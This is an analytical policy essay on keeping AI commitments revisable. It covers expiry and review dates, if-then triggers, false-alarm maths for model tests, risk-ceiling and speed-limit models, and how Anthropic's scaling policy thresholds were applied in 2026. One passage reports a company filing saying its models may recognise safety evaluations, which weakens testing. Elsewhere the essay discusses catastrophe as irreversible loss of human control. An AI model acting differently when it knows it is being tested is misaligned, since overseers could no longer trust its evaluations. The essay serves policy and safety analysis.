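Even without AI, people often add resources to a course that is failing. In a 1976 experiment, the psychologist Barry Staw had business students play executives who divided research money between parts of a company. When the first choice went badly, students who had made it themselves put more money into it the second time than students who had inherited it. The politicians Sheffer and colleagues tested also extended failing programmes more readily than citizens did.

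A target can also outlast its purpose. The United States rushed to build the atomic bomb because it feared that Germany would get one first. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project for that reason, but almost everyone else carried on, and the first test took place two months after Germany surrendered. The project continued partly because the war with Japan gave officials another reason to build the bomb. A government racing to superintelligence because it fears a rival could likewise keep racing after the rival had fallen far behind.

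Persistence is sometimes right, however, because a leader who changes the target after every setback is unlikely to finish anything difficult. In July 1944 the plutonium programme looked like an expensive failure. It produced a working bomb a year later because its leaders changed the method but kept the goal.

Escalation and lock-in are worse together. In the past, when leaders refused to admit a mistake, voters or successors could eventually drop the policy. If AI systems faithfully carry out the original instructions and nobody can replace the people who gave them, a leader's reluctance to admit one mistake could make the policy permanent.

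### Making a commitment easier to leave

The simplest safeguard is to make the commitment temporary. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* proposes that major new laws and institutions should end after a set period unless legislators renew them. Thomas Jefferson wanted every law and constitution to expire after 19 years, so that no generation could bind the next. Forethought considers temporary rules most suitable for questions that people don't yet know enough to decide well, such as what rights to give AI systems and who may own resources in space.

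Temporary terms can also make agreement easier. Countries set up Intelsat, the first global communications satellite network, under interim agreements. After five years they began negotiating permanent agreements, which came into force four years later. Other countries were more willing to join an American-led project because the first terms were temporary.

If AI speeds up change, legislators need to set a law's expiry period carefully. At ten times the present pace, a two-year law would span as much change as a 20-year law does now. Forethought suggests measuring the period in computation instead of years. This would follow the pace of AI more closely, but the law could expire before legislators are ready. Suppose yearly computation grows tenfold each year and a law expires after 1,111 times the first year's amount. It would expire after four years (1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000), but at the end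 of the third year 90% of its allowance would still be left.

An expiry date doesn't guarantee a serious debate either. Sixteen surveillance provisions of the US Patriot Act were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress briefly extended them, then made 14 permanent in March 2006. Deadlocked legislators can also let a useful protection lapse.

A commitment with a review date won't lapse by accident, because it continues unless somebody changes it. But that also makes reviews easier to ignore, and a fixed timetable may be too slow. If reviews take place every five years and a target is equally likely to start failing at any time, the next review will be two and a half years away, on average, when the failure begins.

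Research on artificial agents bears on how often to reconsider a long-term target. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, discusses simulations in which an agent moves around a grid, collecting points by filling holes that appear and disappear. Agents that never reconsidered before finishing a task did best when the grid changed slowly, while those that reconsidered constantly did best when it changed very fast. Cariani thinks both are cruder than watching for relevant changes. He proposes that an agent should reopen a plan when a conflicting option looks much better on some feature that takes almost no effort to check. By the same rule, a minister could consider a treaty offer that conflicted with the current target if it would double the number of inspected data centres. An easy test has the same advantage in national policy, though policy is far messier than a grid.

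Adaptive plans go further by specifying in advance which signs would call for a change of course and what the change would be. Under London's long-term plan for flooding on the Thames, planners monitor indicators such as sea level and the condition of existing defences, and can bring forward or delay major works as these change. A plan for AI could use signs such as a rival withdrawing from the race or a small group controlling most computing power. Forethought's example is a limit on claiming space resources that would start only when the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. Governments may accept such a rule more easily now, while nobody has much to lose by it.

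| Safeguard | What happens if nobody acts | Where it fits best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim agreement | Depends on the terms, so negotiators should settle this first | Bargains between governments | Early winners may block the permanent terms |
| Expiry date | The commitment ends | New powers for officials or companies | Careless renewal, or loss of a needed protection |
| Review date | The commitment continues | Protections that should not lapse | Reviewers may approve it out of habit |
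| Adaptive plan | The commitment continues until a named sign appears | Targets in fast-changing conditions | The real problem may be one nobody named |

A leader can combine these, for example by giving an agency new powers for two years and checking monthly for signs that it is misusing them. How sensitive the signs should be depends on the stakes. If a review takes 1 unit of effort and delay, and catching a wrong target would save 50, it is worthwhile whenever a sign raises the chance that the target is wrong above 2%. People defend their own choices, so someone who didn't choose the target should watch for the signs and have the authority to start a review.

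### Is the target ready to adopt?

Before committing to a target, a leader can ask five questions about it. Answering the first takes about an hour, so the leader should do that well before any crisis.

1. **Does it narrow the choice?** Two officials apply the target separately to the same ten options. If each keeps two or three, and mostly the same ones, it works as a filter. If they keep eight, or disagree about half, it needs more detail.
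2. **Can people with different ideals accept it?** A target that only one party or country supports will probably last no longer than that party's time in office, or will need force to last.
3. **Does it leave the method open?** Officials should be able to name at least two ways of reaching it, and to drop one without giving up the goal.
4. **What would show that it is wrong?** The leader writes down the signs and names the person who will watch for them.
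5. **Can a successor abandon it?** Later leaders need both the legal power and the practical means, including control over any AI systems that carry it out.

A target that fails the first question won't help with a rushed decision, though it may still be worth discussing. A target that fails the fifth is too dangerous to adopt, unless what it makes permanent protects people's ability to choose later, as regular elections do.

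Kennedy's Moon goal would have passed all five tests. Viatopia in its present form does well on the second and third but fails the first. A leader could adopt a narrower version now, such as a commitment that no person, company or government will gain powers over AI that later elections or courts can't take away. Two officials could apply that commitment to a list of options in minutes, and people with very different hopes for the future would have reason to support it.

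## Setting rules and triggers before the crisis

An adaptive plan names certain signs in advance, called triggers, that each set off an agreed response. AI companies often call this an if-then commitment, meaning that if a model reaches a certain level of ability, the company must take a specific action.

People can agree on a trigger while disagreeing about the danger. An official who doubts that AI will ever greatly speed up AI research gives up little by accepting a slowdown that starts only if that happens. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, makes this argument for thresholds on automated AI research. It thinks part of the disagreement over slowing down comes from different forecasts of how far automation will go.

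### The parts of a trigger

Suppose a government worries that new models could help criminals attack power grids. Its trigger might look like this:

| Part | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | What people measure | How many of 100 simulated grid attacks the model completes alone |
| Threshold | What level counts | 20 attacks |
| Response | What happens next | The company holds the release for 30 days while a second laboratory tests the model |
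| Declaration | Who says the model has reached the threshold | A government test centre, within two days |
| Ending | What lifts the response | The model passes further tests, or the 30 days run out and the minister does not extend them |

The threshold has to be low enough to leave time for the response. IFP cites data showing that the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months. If an ability grows at that rate and safeguards against it take seven months to build, the threshold can be at most half the dangerous level. If progress becomes twice as fast, it can be at most a quarter of that level.

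It is easy to neglect how a restriction will end. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models, for example, had no end date. Officials who fear that a restriction will become permanent may hesitate to declare that a model has reached the threshold, and companies will fight harder over the measurement.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose 5% of new models are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, the results would be:

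| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 855 | 860 |

Only about 32% of flagged models (45 of 140) are dangerous, even though the test is fairly accurate, because safe models far outnumber dangerous ones. A flag therefore supports a short, reversible response, such as holding the release while others test the model, but is weak grounds for destroying the model or banning it permanently.

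Holding every flagged model is worthwhile if the harm from releasing a dangerous model is more than about 2.1 times the loss from delaying a safe one (95/45). Above 171 times (855/5), the government should also hold the models that passed, so the test no longer affects the decision. A response that causes a larger loss when the model is safe is justified only if the harm it prevents is proportionally larger.

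A second, independent test of the same quality would flag about 40 of the 45 dangerous models and 10 of the 95 safe ones. A model that fails both tests has about an 81% chance of being dangerous, which could justify a much stronger response. But a model that fails the first test and passes the second still has a 5% chance of being dangerous, the same as before any testing. Another pass would lower the risk to 0.6%, the same as for a model that passed its first test. The rule for ending a hold should therefore require at least two passes.

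These figures assume that the tests' errors are independent. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, report that Anthropic says in its share prospectus that models may be aware of its evaluations and that this significantly limits its ability to assess their safety. A model that recognises one test may also recognise the next, and passing the second would then be much weaker evidence that the model is safe.

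### Promising both safety and speed

A trigger for one model doesn't determine how fast the whole industry should develop AI. Governments that want to slow AI development usually want to promise both that the danger will stay below some level and that the delay will not let a rival take the lead. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) examines whether a regulator can make both promises before knowing how productive safety research is.

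The first promise is a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe, by which Gan means an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The second is a deadline, which limits how many months AI may be delayed in reaching any level of ability. Gan takes most of the numbers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. A rival would need about a year to catch up, so the deadline allows 12 months of delay.

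In the model, the danger at any moment is:

danger = (state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−S)

State hazard is the danger of using a model of a given ability, and step hazard is the danger of training a stronger one. Each increase of 0.69 in S, the stock of safety knowledge, halves the danger. While a pause lasts, it removes the step hazard but not the state hazard.

Both promises together require a minimum productivity:

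1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard is 2.82 a month, which would mean about a 94% chance of catastrophe within a month. This is 57 times the ceiling of 0.0492, so S has to reach at least ln 57, or 4.05. That is nearly six halvings.
2. If the company puts all its computing power into safety research, and the research is as productive as Gan assumes, S grows by 0.236 a month. Reaching 4.05 takes 17.2 months.
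3. The deadline allows 18 + 12 = 30 months.
4. If research is only a fraction a as productive, it takes 17.2/a months. This fits into 30 months only if a is at least 0.57.

If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no rule can meet both the ceiling and the deadline. A regulator could still enforce the ceiling by giving up the deadline. In Gan's simulations, a company that slows down just enough to stay under the ceiling needs 25 months of delay at half the assumed productivity and 52 months at a quarter, and no delay is long enough if safety research achieves nothing.

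Rules that fix how companies divide their computing power have the opposite weakness. They keep to a timetable, but the risk depends on how well safety research works. One such rule limits capability research to 7.7% of computing power and reserves 25% for safety. If safety research turns out to be useless, this rule makes catastrophe about 5 percentage points more likely than developing AI at full speed would, because society spends longer with each dangerous model.

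### Learn first, then replay

The 57% figure is only a minimum, because it leaves no computing power for building better models. Gan therefore looks for a policy that could work in practice. Under this policy, the company puts everything into safety research for a year while its models stay at the same level, then follows its original development path 12 months late.

The delay also helps because computing power keeps growing. In the scenario it quadruples in a year, so work that would have taken 50% of the company's computing power now takes 12.5%. The other 87.5% can still be used for safety research during development. This policy keeps both promises if research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes. The threshold is higher than 57% mainly because development brings back the step hazard, which doubles the danger at the last stage and requires another halving.

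| | Full speed | A year of learning, then replay with all spare computing power on safety | Cheapest replay that works at the assumed productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months of learning first | 0 | 12 | 7.5 |
| Lowest productivity at which both promises hold | Ceiling fails at the assumed productivity | 69% | 100% |
| Chance of catastrophe | 75% at the assumed productivity | 8% at 69%, 2% at 100% | 8% at 100% |
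| Value of services that customers lose over five years | None | 13% | 4.1% |
| Over the first two years | None | All | 52% |

Better evidence about the productivity of safety research would help a regulator who could use it to rule out anything below the assumed level. That regulator would need to ask customers to give up less than a third as much. Between 57% and 69%, nobody yet knows whether any policy would keep both promises.

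The year-long version would be harder on a company than the 13% loss suggests. Customers would get nothing for 30 months, and the calculation assumes that full service then resumes. A company with large bills for chips and data centres could not survive this without outside money. The cheaper version leaves 39% of computing power for customers once development restarts, but they would still get nothing for the first seven and a half months.

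### How far to trust the scenario

All the main inputs are judgements, including the productivity of safety research. Gan estimated that productivity by working backwards from the AI Futures Project's guess that strict outside risk assessments would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%, and treated those assessments as equivalent to a 12-month pause. The 57% and 69% figures are fractions of a number that depends on this guess, and that number will be wrong if the guess is.

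The 75% starting risk is also far above many other estimates. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median answers were 5% to 10%. A lower starting risk leaves the 57% and 69% unchanged in Gan's calculations, but only because the ceiling falls along with the risk. If the regulator kept the original ceiling, the promises would be easier to keep.

The results also depend on early safety knowledge remaining useful for later models. If half of it is lost as AI grows more capable, the case for learning at the start is weaker, and the replay policy needs research to be more productive than Gan assumes. In Bostrom's timing model, it is better to save a pause until the dangerous system exists. In Gan's scenario, waiting helps noticeably only if stronger models make safety research more productive and early knowledge also fades. If productivity triples and half the knowledge is lost, the best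 time to start a year-long pause moves from the beginning to month 9.2, but pausing then lowers the chance of catastrophe by only three percentage points more than pausing at the beginning.

A monthly ceiling can also allow a high total risk. If the danger stayed at the ceiling of 0.0492 a month for 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77% (1 − e^(−1.476)), slightly more than at full speed. Under the replay policy, the chance is 8% because the danger stays far below the ceiling most of the time. A regulator who wants to limit the total risk should do so directly, as Gan suggests, and not rely on a monthly ceiling.

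The scenario also shows how late a trigger based on present danger could come. At full speed, three-quarters of the risk falls in the last three of the 18 months, and the danger first passes the ceiling in month 13. Safety research started then would have very little time to take effect.

### A limit that moves with the evidence

Gan's regulator doesn't know how well safety research works. Regulators also don't know what companies have learned privately about their own models. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a company scaling up a technology that may turn out to be beneficial or harmful. Nobody can reverse an increase in scale. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, and it either cares less about the harm or gains more from success than society does.

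One proposal is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far a company may scale up by each date. The regulator sets the cap at the level they would choose if they ran the technology using only their own information. They then raise it faster or more slowly as evidence comes in from use of the technology and from the passage of time. Below the cap, the company pays no tax or penalty.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this rule is "robust", meaning that no other rule they consider has a better worst case across everything the company might learn and every preference the model allows. The company may know nothing more than the regulator, and then no rule can do better than the regulator's own best plan, so no rule can guarantee more than that plan's value. The speed limit guarantees that much because a company that is more eager than society to go ahead will stay below the cap only if it has a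 good reason for caution, and in that case society benefits from the caution too.

A rule that is robust in this sense can still be unsafe, because if every available rule has a terrible worst case, so does the best one. The model also has only one company, which obeys the cap, and no foreign rival.

A tax on development would be a poor substitute for a cap. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) describes a company that sees no disaster and becomes slightly more confident with each step. It may stay just optimistic enough to keep paying the tax and continue development, even when a regulator with the same beliefs would stop. In the model, the resulting losses for society have no upper limit. A hard cap stops the company no matter how optimistic it becomes.

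### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In it, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic defined the early levels in detail and left the later ones mostly undefined.

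The policy had some success. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards to stop its models from helping people make chemical and biological weapons. It says it applied safeguards as a precaution when it could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

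- **The thresholds were ambiguous.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before they finished.
- **Governments moved slowly.** Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade them to act.
- **One company could not meet the higher standards alone.** RAND considers security against the most capable states "currently not possible" and thinks it will probably require help from national security agencies.

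Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still commits the company to delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every relevant competitor can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and must then match them. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. Neither covers a close race with one careless competitor, although that is probably when Anthropic would lose the most by pausing and when a pause would be most needed.

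Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. The company's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether its risk assessment is adequate. The board and the trust that oversees the company must also approve if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger others already create.

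### Deciding whether the threshold was met

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, questioned how Anthropic measured its own progress. In May, it reviewed the company's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. A staff survey Anthropic used provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions.

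At the start of November, UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* reported a filing in which Anthropic said it might soon reach the threshold. The company also admitted that it had not always recognised a large speed-up promptly. On 5 November METR published the results of an 11-week investigation with access to Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported that METR also said Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

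Five days later, Anthropic said in another amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the progress it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

METR's figure could support either answer. Its baseline was the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. If AI was already improving faster then than it did on average from 2018 to 2024, 1.9 times that pace could easily be more than double the 2018 to 2024 average. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the threshold looked "already" crossed. But the policy refers to what a model can do, and AI may not have caused all of the speed-up. If it caused only a little over half of the extra 0.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.5 times METR's baseline, which is short of a doubling.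 Anthropic could have avoided much of this argument by fixing the benchmark, the baseline and the share due to AI before anyone knew the result.

Declaring a threshold based on a forecast makes sense if the response takes time. At twice the old pace, as much progress happened during METR's 11-week investigation as would have happened in 22 weeks before. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a test result, and they could not see much of the evidence for this one. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company's redactions made METR's work harder to check but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster. That is a real danger, though a government evaluator could have examined the evidence in private.

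The declaration did not start a pause. Once Anthropic has a highly capable model, version 3.0 of the policy requires it to get a full outside review of any risk report with significant redactions and to pursue goals such as keeping records of all critical AI development work. Anthropic can do both while it continues to train stronger models.

### Proposals to pace the frontier

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Their letter did not specify what pacing would involve. IFP examined the letter's claims and found good evidence that AI is taking over more AI research, but much less evidence about how far this will speed up progress or how dangerous it will be.

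IFP proposes that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation draw up thresholds for automated research that poses severe risks. If a company passed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power to safety research, defences against AI misuse, or making existing AI more widely useful. This could still allow much faster progress than today's and, unlike a complete halt, would keep the chips in use.

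The proposal does not yet give numbers for its thresholds, and passing one would only lead officials to consider shifting resources. IFP thinks the main benefit would come from officials and companies planning together for the "day after" an explosive rise in AI abilities. It does not want companies to commit to particular guidelines now.

Amodei called for slower progress in an essay on 12 September. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed, according to The Indian Express. Wang and Soni note that Anthropic released a new model 10 days after the essay. They also report that safety work used about 6% of the company's computing power for AI research in a sample week in July. Safety gets a slightly larger share in Gan's full-speed scenario, about 9% (5 units for every 50 used for capability research).

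The US government's main measure so far contains only part of a trigger. Lawfare reported in October that a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and that the order disclaimed any licensing requirement. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot check whether it includes a threshold or what officials would do if a model crossed one.

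Members of Congress have proposed stronger rules. On 4 December 2026 Transformer described three major proposals, none of them law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on how fast AI abilities grow.

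Another bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, contains a trigger for models that companies use only internally. IFP says it would require a report if a model showed, without prompting, that it could materially speed up or automate AI research. The government would then learn about a danger before release, but "materially" would need a numerical definition to avoid the kind of argument Anthropic's threshold caused.

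| Rule | What sets it off | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 | A model nears the next danger level without adequate safeguards | Anthropic | Pause until the safeguards are ready |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 | A highly capable model, plus a clear lead or careful competitors | Anthropic | Delay until it can argue that the risk is contained or match its competitors, or until it loses its lead |
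| IFP's proposal | A company passes a threshold for automated research | The government, using agreed guidelines | Officials consider encouraging a shift to safety and wider use |
| MONITOR Act | A company wants to release an advanced model | A Commerce Department regulator | No release without approval |

### Whether such rules hold when they bind

Anthropic dropped its unconditional commitment to pause about eight months before it declared that it had reached a threshold for dangerous acceleration. Sceptics can reasonably conclude that companies keep safety rules only until the rules hurt their business. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi interprets the company's October filing to mean that it will not slow frontier AI development on its own and would lose to rivals if it failed to automate its research. A company in that position would have found it very hard to keep a promise to stop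 that research.

But the same company kept its promise on biological safeguards in 2025, although it was unsure that its models had passed the threshold. Those safeguards came at what Anthropic calls a reasonable cost and did not allow competitors to overtake it. The two cases suggest that voluntary triggers can work when the response is a small burden on the company and are unreliable when it is a large one. Two cases from one company are weak evidence, and Anthropic's explanation that the thresholds were ambiguous is also partly right, because a vague threshold makes it easier to abandon a rule without openly breaking it.

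Outside enforcement gives a company a financial reason to comply only if the expected penalty is greater than the gain from breaking the rule, or d × P > G, where d is the probability of the penalty, P is its size, and G is the gain. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers. Thezvi puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or $1 million about every eight minutes. A regulator that can block a release has far more influence. A rule that binds all American companies also removes the fear of losing to a domestic competitor.

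Governments can abandon rules too. A president who believes China is about to take the lead has much the same reason to drop a limit as a company with competitors close behind. IFP thinks domestic enforcement may be feasible now but could put American companies at a disadvantage. A reliable agreement with China would need better ways to verify what each side's computers are doing, so IFP recommends building a fully verifiable data centre to test verification methods.

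The design of a rule can reduce the temptation to drop it. Gan's deadline limits the delay to what the lead allows, so a leader can follow the rule without giving up the lead. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that, when the technology has a finite number of levels, their speed limit is the only robust rule that a regulator would never have reason to replace later, because the cap already changes with the evidence. Neither model includes a rival who responds to the rule, so we can't conclude that either rule would survive a real race. But the models give some reason to expect that a short hold or a moving cap will last longer than an open-ended pause.

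Rehearsal can show that a planned response is impossible while there is still time to change it, though it can't make a company want to give up revenue. If officials had practised the June order with Anthropic, they would have learned that the company could not reliably check its users' nationality. Players in RAND's exercises asked for plans of this kind. There is no direct evidence yet that rehearsed triggers for AI hold better than unrehearsed ones, but a practice run is much less disruptive than a mistaken shutdown.

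Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, which is as long as the full-speed period in Gan's scenario. Officials and companies don't need a new law to begin practising. They could take one threshold, agree who would declare that it had been crossed, and rehearse the first two days after that, including the telephone calls, the second test and the conditions for lifting the hold. They could then fix whatever failed and repeat the exercise with the next generation of models.
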